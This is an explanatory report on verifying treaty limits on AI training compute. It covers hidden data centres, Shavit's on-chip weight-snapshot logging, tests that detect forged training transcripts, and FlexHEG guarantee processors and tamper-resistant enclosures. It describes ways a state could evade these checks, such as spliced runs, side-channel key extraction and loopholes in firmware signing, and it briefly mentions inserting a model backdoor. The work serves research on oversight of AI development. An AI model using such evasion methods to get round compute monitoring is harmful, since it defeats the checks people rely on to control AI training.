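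Power and cooling would be manageable for an undersea data centre, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and the sea is cold. The main obstacle is repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Common repairs, such as unplugging and reseating a network connector, must be done by hand, and with current designs a crew would have to raise the whole pod. Teague and colleagues think a state could instead install many spare chips and links, though this would take a lot of money and time.

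Once such a cluster was running, its heat would probably not reveal it. In their calculation, 200 MW of heat enters the top ten metres of water across a cluster 100 metres wide. A current of 0.17 metres per second is enough to keep the warming below 0.3 °C, which is within the sea's natural variation, and most coastal currents are faster. In a lake or sheltered bay, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so a careful state would avoid calm water.

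Sound is a slightly better clue. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the coastal state's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometres out to sea. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the verifier would probably need a sonar image from an underwater drone to be sure.

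The verifier's best chance of finding an undersea data centre would come during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables the site would need. Most carry transponders, and radar satellites can find ships that have switched theirs off. If the state finished construction before the agreement began, only later repair visits would be visible. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would probably prefer an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines. They discuss these likelier options only briefly and give little idea of how well a verifier could detect them.

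The doubts about underwater training also depend on cluster size. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about three days. At the rate Meta experienced, that means around fourteen interruptions. A state might well handle these with spare chips and restarts, without raising any pods.

### What a hidden site could train

The treaty's threshold determines whether a search is good enough. The table uses the run-time formula with 40% utilisation, and its three right-hand columns match the training bans in the published proposals.

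| Hidden H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10–15 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1–1.5 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 100–150 kW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |

If the ban were set at 10²⁷ FLOP, searching for buildings would help a lot. A state would need about 100,000 chips to break the limit within a year, and a site of that size is hard to hide. At 10²⁵, a site near the limit of detection would need only a month. At 10²⁴, the level in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 1,000 chips could reach the limit in a month inside a building that looks from above like a hotel or a supermarket. Searching for buildings is not enough to enforce a threshold that low. The draft treaty would also monitor clusters as small as 16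 H100s, which use about as much electricity as 16 American homes.

Restrictions on research would be even harder to enforce this way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading openly published models. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

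Chip accounting could support a low threshold by limiting how many chips there are to hide, but only if the accounts were extremely precise. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, verifiers only have to search for chips that a state hid before joining, and that stock cannot grow. This is a good reason to start the accounts early. But the million or so H100-equivalents that might remain untraced today would fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each. To rule out even one site of 1,000 in a world stock of 20 million, the verifier would need an error below 0.005%.

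A fixed hidden stock of chips also becomes more useful as algorithms improve. After one year of the six-fold progress that Ho and colleagues estimate, a site with 1,000 H100s could match today's 290-day run in about 48 days.

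## Logging weight snapshots on the chip: Shavit's 2023 design

Even if a verifier finds every chip, a state could train a forbidden model at a declared site. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to catch such runs, and much later work builds on it. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train.) In this design, each AI chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the owner keeps a record of every training run. Inspectors read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask the owner to match each one to a declared run.

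Shavit assumes that the prover would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. A state could refuse inspection, but other states would take that as a sign of guilt.

### What the chip records

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split its weights into shards, one per chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly stops the work, copies the shard to the owner's own storage, computes a hash of it, and saves the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and cannot resume work until the server confirms receipt. The weights stay with the owner in both versions. If the timing were predictable, the owner could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

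A shard contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the run's training data, settings and starting point. Two different runs are therefore extremely unlikely to produce the same shard, which makes it a good fingerprint of the training that led up to it.

The firmware has to locate the weights in memory, and their location varies from program to program. Shavit suggests either recording the running program as well, so that inspectors can work out the location later, or having a trusted server approve programs in advance. A harder problem is that AI chips also run other large calculations, such as climate models, which the firmware can't easily distinguish from training. Until someone solves this, he would exempt some chips from logging. That would leave a serious gap in a treaty, because a state that could exempt 1% of a million H100s would have 10,000 unlogged chips, enough for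 a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

### How often to log and how many chips to inspect

Shavit gives no formula for the best logging frequency and instead chooses a value. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it takes at least one in a monitoring period of Tₘ days is:

1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)

Shavit sets f at 0.1 per day, or one snapshot every ten days on average, and Tₘ at 30 days, which gives a 95% chance that a chip logs at least one snapshot in that time. Doubling the frequency would reduce the number of inspections needed by only about 5%, while halving it would increase the number by 22%.

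Frequent snapshots can slow training, because the other chips in a run may have to wait while one copies its shard. At Shavit's frequency, a cluster of 10,000 chips takes a snapshot every 86 seconds. If each snapshot paused the whole cluster for a second, the owner would lose just over 1% of its computing time. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, the loss would be about 12%. A treaty that banned only very large runs could require less frequent snapshots, since such runs leave traces on many more chips.

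The number of chips to inspect in each period is:

s = [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

Here p is the detection probability the verifier wants, H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips the owner has.

Training a projected 280-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, one of Shavit's examples, would take 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 running at full speed performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs 314 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen one has a 0.314% chance of belonging to the run. A chip that belongs to the run has a 95% chance of holding a snapshot, so one inspection has about a 0.3% chance of finding the run. For a 90% chance, inspectors must check 771 chips over the year, or about 64 a month.

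| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year, owner with 1,000 chips | With 100,000 chips | With 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion parameters (projected) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion parameters (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
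| Chinchilla, 10 trillion parameters (projected) | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | too few chips | too few chips | 58 |

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors a worldwide scheme would need. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to make about 232,000 checks a year to catch a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 people, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

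By Shavit's figures, when a run uses a small share of the chips, the verifier needs about 2.4 inspections for every run of that size that the whole stock could complete in a year. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could complete 63,000 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP a year at full speed, so checking for runs of that size would take about 153,000 inspections and 153 inspectors. The ban at 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path* would need two inspectors. The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would need about 1,500, more than five times as many as the IAEA had.

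The inspection workload would also rise quickly. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls six-fold a year and the world's stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of inspections needed to catch a training run with that capability grows fifteen-fold a year.

The formula's stated chance of detection applies only to runs of at least 2H, because a snapshot from the first H FLOP doesn't prove that the owner continued training past H. Setting H at half the treaty's limit solves this but doubles the number of inspections. Detection may also come up to a month after the run has ended, by which time the state may have copied the finished model. To detect a run earlier, the verifier has to set H even lower.

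Changing the number of chips in the run does little to help an owner avoid detection. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes a hundred times as long, because inspectors have more monitoring periods in which to find one of the chips. Using more chips for a shorter time slightly raises the chance of detection, because the same total number of snapshots is spread across more chips.

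### Matching a snapshot to a declared run

Inspectors can visit the data centre, or the owner can remove a server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. The inspectors check the chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The owner must already have reported a training run that would have produced each hash. Small runs must be reported too, because inspectors cannot tell from a single shard how large its run was.

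The record of a run, called a training transcript, contains:

- the training program and its settings, including the random numbers it used;
- the training data, in the order in which the model saw them;
- copies of the full model, called checkpoints, saved at intervals during training.

With a genuine transcript, the verifier can work out how much computing the run took, look for forbidden data and test the finished model. The owner first commits to the transcript by giving the verifier hashes of its files. Later, the owner loads the files into a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The cluster runs the verifier's tests and reports only whether the owner passed.

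Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the cluster repeats only selected segments. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for that segment and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the segment ends at a snapshot, it compares the result with the logged shard as well. Small hardware differences mean that the numbers rarely agree exactly, so the verifier has to allow some error. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measure it as:

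error = ‖Ŵ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W − W₀‖)

W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W is the reported checkpoint at its end, and Ŵ is the checkpoint the verifier gets by retraining. The double bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. The formula compares the difference between W and Ŵ with how far the weights moved during the segment.

### Why a transcript is hard to forge

This method comes from "proof of learning", which other researchers proposed in 2021 to let developers prove that they had trained a model. Later papers found ways to fool the original version. Forgery is harder to prevent under a treaty, because the state has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to use more computing power on a forgery than on the original run.

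A forger could start the supposed run from weights already close to the finished model. It could also construct training examples that push the weights in the direction it wants. Choi and colleagues block both tricks by making the starting weights and the order of the data depend on the data themselves:

seed = hash(hash(d₁), hash(d₂), …, hash(dₙ), r)

The d's are the items of training data, and r is a number the owner chooses so that it can run several experiments on the same data. A public formula turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, and therefore both the starting weights and the order. The forger cannot tailor an example to a particular moment in training, because it has to fix all the examples before it knows their order or what the weights will be when each one is used.

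This defence shows that nobody could easily find a second dataset that leads to the same model. The verifier still has to check that the checkpoints come from training on the declared data. Choi and colleagues found a cheap test for this, based on how well a model predicts text it has just seen:

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on a training example

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In their experiments, memorisation of each data segment was on average highest at the checkpoint right after it, then faded. If a checkpoint shows no such peak for the data supposedly used just before it, the owner probably invented it.

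They tested four kinds of forgery on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters:

- **Joining two runs.** The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the segments that supposedly came before it.
- **Filling the gap with averages of two checkpoints.** This hid the jump, but the invented checkpoints did not show the usual memorisation.
- **Training on undeclared data.** The memorisation test missed this because the verifier did not have the data. Unusually large weight changes pointed to the affected segment, and retraining it exposed the forgery.
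- **Skipping declared data.** The memorisation test distinguished honest segments from those in which the model had skipped as little as 5% of the data.

Joining two runs is the most dangerous of these forgeries for a compute limit. A state could hide most of the computing by attaching the last part of a forbidden run to the beginning of a small one. The tests caught this kind of forgery in two ways. They can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which hardly changes the total computing but would matter if the treaty banned certain training data or if the state wanted to insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off).

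The new tests took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training run, not counting any retraining. However, the GPT-2 run took only about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and even the lowest proposed ban would apply to runs 150,000 times larger. The memorisation effect was clearer in a model with a billion parameters, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training. Choi and colleagues do not claim that their tests detect every forgery. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger cannot know what to prepare for.

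### What papers from 2025 and 2026 add

Baker and colleagues describe an attack that the GPT-2 experiments did not cover. An owner could declare a "training" program that reads precomputed weights hidden in its data and writes them into the model. Retraining a segment with that program would give exactly the reported result. They think the random data order and the memorisation test might expose the attack, but they would also have verifiers check that the program actually trains the model.

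They also argue that a state cannot devote much computing power to forgery if the verifier can account for the use of all the state's chips. They propose that verifiers also reproduce intermediate results inside the model and compare the model's progress with the usual relationship between computing power and performance. They do not know which combination of checks would be enough.

*PoTS* (2025) presents a method for checking individual training steps during the run, instead of waiting for the complete transcript. The method is meant to detect backdoors, which the earlier tests cannot yet detect, at the step where someone inserts them.

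Other researchers are trying to replace retraining with zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove that the result of a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Shavit considered these proofs far too slow for training large models. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that researchers have since begun to extend them from inference to parts of training.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The owner commits to a model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the proof shows how well that model predicts them. The proof does not cover the weight updates made during training, so it cannot show how much computing went into the model. A state could use it to prove that a model scores below an agreed level on a test, but not that the training run stayed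 below 10²⁵ FLOP.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists proof of training, including Shavit's version, among mechanisms that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### Can the verifier trust the chip?

The sampling formula assumes that chips log correctly or that inspectors will notice tampering. Chips therefore need secure boot, and the chipmaker must sign only firmware that logs. The chips must also reject older signed firmware that lacks logging. To stop an owner from installing the right firmware only just before an inspection, each chip would have to attest well in advance that it had the update.

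A chipmaker's signature proves little if the chipmaker helps the state cheat. American inspectors would worry about this with Huawei's chips in China, and Chinese inspectors would worry about it with Nvidia's chips in the United States. Shavit recommends building the security parts of chips from published designs that both sides can examine. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the finished chips match the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

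Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security. He relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards, since most physical attacks leave marks. However, an owner might work out the signing key by measuring the chip's timing or power use, which leaves no marks. The owner could then send false hashes to the verifier's server without inspectors seeing any damage to the chip. Storing the hashes on the chip removes the need to rely on signed messages, but it works only if the owner cannot rewrite that memory.

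Baker and colleagues expect that the current and next generations of AI chips will probably not be secure enough for verification. They note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies that became known in 2024.

In 2023, Shavit was concerned about hundreds of thousands of existing chips, many without the necessary features. There are now millions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers and could use security features that chips already have. That could bring logging to many existing chips without replacing them, but the logging would have the same weaknesses as those features. This may be good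 enough against companies or careless owners. O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, an open problem.

### Reinforcement learning and the limits of a "run"

The forgery tests suit pretraining, in which a model learns from a large collection of text that exists before the run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attempts become training data during the run, so the owner cannot hash them all beforehand to fix the starting weights and the data order. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning.

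One version handles data that arrive in large batches, using a new seed for each batch, but it assumes that the owner has the whole batch before training on it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the owner did not generate the data in a way that would make forgery easier. The owner could also save all the model's attempts, so that the verifier only has to repeat the weight updates. The verifier would then need to check separately that the model really made those attempts. Nobody has tested these proposals as thoroughly as the pretraining checks, which have had only small trials.

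Chips still log weights during reinforcement learning, so the sampling scheme can find such a run even if its transcript is easier to forge. The treaty has to define how to measure the run's computing, because much of it may go into generating attempts, possibly on different chips from those that update the weights. A limit that counted only pretraining would leave out all the computing used for reinforcement learning.

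A treaty also has to define where a run begins. If a state downloads DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and adds 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the resulting model has had more than forty times as much training in total as the state itself did. Shavit would require every run to start from verifiably random weights, so that an owner cannot present one long run as several short ones. That rule would also exclude downloaded models, unless the treaty permitted specific ones as starting points and counted their earlier training.

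*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists other ways to get around a training threshold, such as teaching a new model to imitate a larger one, or enlarging a model after its initial training. Transcripts show how the owner made the model, so the treaty could set rules for each of these methods. Shavit also allows for rules that have little to do with pretraining, such as a cap on the test scores of any model that has received more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning in writing code.

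### Large-scale inference

Chips that serve a finished model hold the same weights from one snapshot to the next. Shavit therefore regards inference as an easy case, since one transcript of the model's training can account for many snapshots. But a snapshot identifies the model without showing whether it was answering customers' questions or producing training data for a secret successor. Baker and colleagues propose that the owner keep the model's prompts and outputs so that the verifier can rerun a random sample of them.

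Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer on each question. This takes no further training, so it never crosses a training threshold. Scher and Thiergart expect that international rules may have to focus more on inference or the training that follows pretraining. Snapshots could support a limit on inference, because they show how widely a state is using each model. If 300 of 1,000 randomly chosen chips held one model's weights in their latest snapshot, about 30% of the state's chips would be running it.

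### Training spread over many sites

Spreading a run over several data centres helps a cheat only if some of the chips escape inspection, since inspectors choose chips from a register regardless of location. Suppose ten states with 100,000 chips each share the 314-chip run from the earlier example. The chance of detection falls from 90% to about 21% if only one state faces 771 inspections a year, but stays at 90% if each of them does. Shavit therefore wants an international verifier to treat all the world's chips as one stock.

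Scher and Thiergart worry about training runs spread over many small sites, and give 5,000 chips as an example of what one site might hold. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, companies have already pretrained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Their methods greatly reduce the data that sites exchange.

Such runs would also complicate the transcripts. If each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites merge their results, the owner could declare the training at each site as a separate run below the threshold. The merges should reveal this, because they change the weights in ways that training on one site's data would not. But inspectors would retrain only a few segments, and the tests that use less compute might miss small, frequent merges. The GPT-2 experiments did not include this kind of forgery.

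Shavit's design exempts consumer chips, such as those in gaming computers, because their slow connections make them poor at large-scale training. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, compared with 64 for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming chip. As training over slow connections improves, the exemption becomes more useful to anyone trying to cheat. Shavit suggests searching for data centres full of consumer chips, controlling the fast switches that connect them, or attaching a monitoring processor to each chip. He rules out monitoring personal computers as ethically unacceptable, so training runs small enough to fit on them would remain outside the scheme.

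## Building rules into new chips: the FlexHEG design

Shavit's chips only keep records, and inspectors might not read them until weeks after a forbidden run has ended. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a design called FlexHEG, which gives each AI chip a second processor that checks the chip's work as it happens and can block it. The fullest account is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a three-part study for the British research agency ARIA.

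David Dalrymple, who came up with the original idea, wanted chips to enforce agreed rules entirely by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. His *flexHEG* (2025) presents the design as a way to secure hardware without giving anyone a hidden channel for surveillance. Petrie and colleagues (2025) gave up part of this vision. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, which require a register of the chips and their locations.

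### A processor and an enclosure

FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that sits between the AI chip and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, encrypt data, sign statements and stop the chip. A sealed enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and, in stricter versions, destroys the AI chip. The design would be public so that every state could audit it, although rival states might still not trust it.

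Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour putting the guarantee processor on the only path by which data enter or leave the AI chip, which reduces the verifier's need to trust the chip itself. They think the easiest option for outside developers would be to use the network card, which connects a server's chips to the rest of the cluster. They estimate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with neighbouring chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and that encrypting its memory traffic would take about 11%. They would also like the guarantee processor to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, so that it can repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations.

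### One training job, from request to report

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and a company wants to train a model with 8 × 10²⁴. It has 2,900 chips as fast as H100s, so the run takes about 80 days.

The company first submits a list of the chips and of the pairs that will exchange data. Each guarantee processor sends a request to the treaty body's server. The server returns the public keys of the approved chips and a signed approval, which can limit the job's duration or bandwidth. Each processor then creates an encryption key for its outgoing data and shares it only with the approved chips. Other chips cannot read the data, so they cannot join the run. In a more private version, the processors look up the public keys in a local table, and nobody outside the company learns how it has arranged the cluster.

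Before training starts, the company switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor sets its FLOP count to zero. During the run, the guarantee processor estimates the number of operations from the chip's internal counters, its instructions or its power use. Whenever a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches a log with the latest count for every chip that contributed to those data. The receiving chip's guarantee processor merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.

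The log has a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, a single running total would count A's operations twice, because B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate entries, A gets the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log takes up only about 30 megabytes.

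When training ends, the entries add up to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The guarantee processors sign a certificate stating that the model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company gives it to the verifier. The certificate does not reveal the exact figure, the training data or the model's design.

A company could try to hide earlier computing by loading a half-trained model and calling it training data. The guarantee processors would therefore hash all incoming data, and an auditor would later inspect the data and confirm that it matches the hashes. Another option is to delay incoming data. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a 10²⁶ FLOP limit per run and a three-month wait before a new run can build on the last one. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would then take about two and a half years, though a state willing to wait that long could still do it.

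The certificate covers only one model, so it does not show whether the company trained others. To show that it did not, the company needs signed records of every job and all idle time on its chips, and the verifier checks that these add up to the chips' full capacity. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. It does not cover hidden chips that have no guarantee processor.

FLOP counting has other gaps. In reinforcement learning, a company may discard a model's failed attempts, and the count might leave out the computing used to produce them. A company could also train several specialised models, each below the limit, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect that a system split this way would perform worse, and suggest accounting for this tactic when setting limits.

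Rules about how a company trains its models are harder to check than rules about quantity. The guarantee processors would need a record of every operation, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about a gigabyte of such records per second. Some rules cannot be checked on the chip at all. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user intends to repair or exploit them.

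### Chips that report and chips that block

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares agreements in which chips only report with agreements in which they also enforce the rules. Under a reporting agreement, a state could still carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would have no valid certificate to show, and the other states could respond, probably by dropping the limits themselves. Under an enforcing agreement, the guarantee processors would halt the run at 10²⁵ FLOP.

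Enforcement makes it harder to leave the agreement suddenly. A government would first have to make ordinary chips or defeat the protection on its existing ones, which gives others time to react. Blocking also works against terrorists and others who aren't deterred by the threat of punishment. But the consequences are worse if the protection fails. A state that secretly learned to disable the limits on its own chips could train freely while everyone else's chips stayed restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone might make enforcement unacceptable to major states.

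They conclude that reporting agreements would probably be more stable, and a simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose two blocs each value the present balance of power at 1 and winning an AI race at 1.5, and value losing or a catastrophe at 0. If the first bloc to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning, and the race has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth:

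0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − p)

This is less than 1 if p is above about 11%, close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie give. If the first bloc's chance of winning were 90%, p would have to be above 26%. The size of the head start therefore matters a lot. Under a reporting agreement, the other bloc can keep the head start small by responding as soon as it detects the breach.

States could also make binding commitments, a compromise between reporting and outside enforcement. A state would lock its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, with no way to unlock them early, and other states could verify the lock before locking theirs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states take turns locking a few chips at a time, so that no state has to commit its whole stock first.

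### Who could change the rules

The rules would need regular changes, if only because compute thresholds have to fall. A guarantee processor would accept new firmware only with enough signatures from authorised parties. If a treaty required signatures from, say, seven of ten states, seven could impose a rule that hurt the other three, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only one of them uses.

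Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto over rule changes. In their basic scheme, a few major states or blocs must all sign every change, and smaller states could share one signature. The drawback is that the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant signatory accepts.

Firmware would also expire, for example after three months, so that owners could not keep using old rules. A chip without a valid version would shut down. This makes the veto dangerous, because any state that holds one could threaten not to sign the next version. If that state had already freed its own chips from the system, it could shut down its rivals' chips and keep using its own.

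To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the signatories extend the current version without changing it. With three signatories, any two could keep the chips running over the third's objection. But two signatories working together could still threaten the third with a shutdown.

If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could also agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring more signatures makes this harder. Chips can also attest which version they are running, but the state could claim that some chips had been lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, to stop the state from approving two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

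A permanent fallback would limit the signatories' power over chip owners. Chips with expired firmware could still run small jobs, or models that the signatories had already approved. However, if the fallback rules had a loophole, nobody could force owners to install a fix.

### Simpler limits: licences and caps on links

Some limits need much less than a full FlexHEG system. With offline licensing, a chip stops after a set time or a set number of processor cycles unless its owner loads a new signed licence. In 2024, Petrie proposed a version that relies on firmware. The chip does not need an internet connection, because the owner can deliver the licence by any route.

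Petrie and colleagues consider expiring licences the only reliable way to switch off chips remotely. The owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a shutdown signal, but cannot forge a licence. Expiring licences would help with gaps in the chip accounts described earlier, since a diverted chip would stop working when its licence ran out.

A licence limits how much a chip computes but not what it computes. A state that pools 2,900 licensed H100s can still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, so the issuer has to check what the chips are doing before it renews their licences. If licences count cycles instead of days, a state can also leave chips idle and save their allowance for a large run.

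Whoever issues the licences has power over every chip owner. A treaty could reduce this power by letting chips accept a licence from any one of several states, but each of those states could then license its own chips without anyone else's consent.

Another simple limit is a cap on the number of chips that can exchange data quickly. Each chip would have fast encrypted links to a fixed group and only a slow connection to everything else. A group of 256 H100s would need about 113 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and just over three years to reach 10²⁵, so a cap of that size would do little to enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken any such cap. O'Gara and colleagues point out that encrypted links would also protect models from theft, which gives owners a reason to want them.

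### Protecting the chip from its owner

The enclosure has to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who may have a government's resources and unlimited access to the chip. If the chips only report on their use, the enclosure mainly has to make tampering visible, since a state that wants to appear compliant will avoid leaving evidence. If the chips enforce rules, a state might openly violate the treaty and break open the enclosures, so each chip has to disable itself before anyone can remove its restrictions.

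**Detection meshes.** A fine conductor winds back and forth through the enclosure wall, and a circuit continuously measures its resistance or capacitance. A cut or hole changes the reading. The circuit can react within milliseconds, but it needs a battery to work when the chip is unplugged. Designers can add temperature, voltage and radiation sensors that each trigger the tamper response independently. Protection depends on that response, because the mesh only detects a break-in.

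**Key erasure and self-destruction.** The basic response to tampering is to erase the chip's signing key, so that the chip can no longer sign reports and the intruder cannot use the key to forge them. But the chip can still compute, so a chip meant to enforce a limit also has to destroy itself. It could contain thousands or millions of antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently, leaving the chip unusable. Antifuses have to be part of the original design, but manufacturers could add capacitors to existing chips to send a damaging surge through the circuits. A false alarm would destroy a chip worth about $30,000.

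**Unclonable identities.** A device can also use a physically unclonable function, which derives its key from tiny physical variations that make each copy of a component unique. If the variations are in the enclosure's mesh, opening the enclosure changes them and destroys the key, even without a battery. A valid signature then assures the verifier that it came from a particular device with an intact enclosure. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so Petrie and Aarne would combine this method with active sensors. Even after the key is destroyed, the chip can still calculate unless it needs the key to run.

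Nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras, and adapting them to data centres would be fairly simple. A seal should show a later inspector that someone has opened an enclosure, though it doesn't stop anyone from doing so. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think a state would still struggle to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without being noticed. If it opened 1% of the enclosures and inspectors recognised only half of the opened ones they saw, about 600 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

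All these methods must allow for cooling and repairs. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tools. A larger enclosure is easier to build, but it holds more chips, so more of them will fail. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's finding that hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 training run. At the rate of hardware faults in that run, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have about ten a year. Not every fault requires someone to open the rack, and spare chips could take over from broken ones.

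The strongest commercial enclosures protect small cryptographic processors, which give off much less heat than AI chips. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 security standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but do not know how much this would cost per device.

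The effort needed per chip matters because a state may need to open only one chip to steal a secret, but thousands to train a forbidden model. If a team took a day to unlock each chip, it would need about eight years for 2,900 chips, and ten teams would need under ten months. If a software flaw worked on every chip at once, the state would not need to open the enclosures.

### Commercial products and prototypes

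Manufacturers already sell some of these functions as confidential computing. The hardware encrypts data while a program is using it and attests to which software it has loaded, so a company can run its model on rented machines without exposing it to the machines' owner. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are building on these features to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. In April 2025, Nvidia's version supported only a single server, and the company did not claim it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. People with physical access have broken commercial secure-computing hardware. The owner can also run different software, so this approach supports reporting but cannot block a forbidden run.

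The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a prototype, led by Northrop Grumman, that pairs Nvidia chips with a separate security component. The component must confirm that the environment is safe before the chips can process critical information. The prototype is meant to protect the owner's data from outsiders, while a device that verifies a treaty has to protect its records from the owner.

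FlexHEG exists only as early prototypes. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a proof of concept that was being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype was monitoring a chip by measuring its power use in detail.

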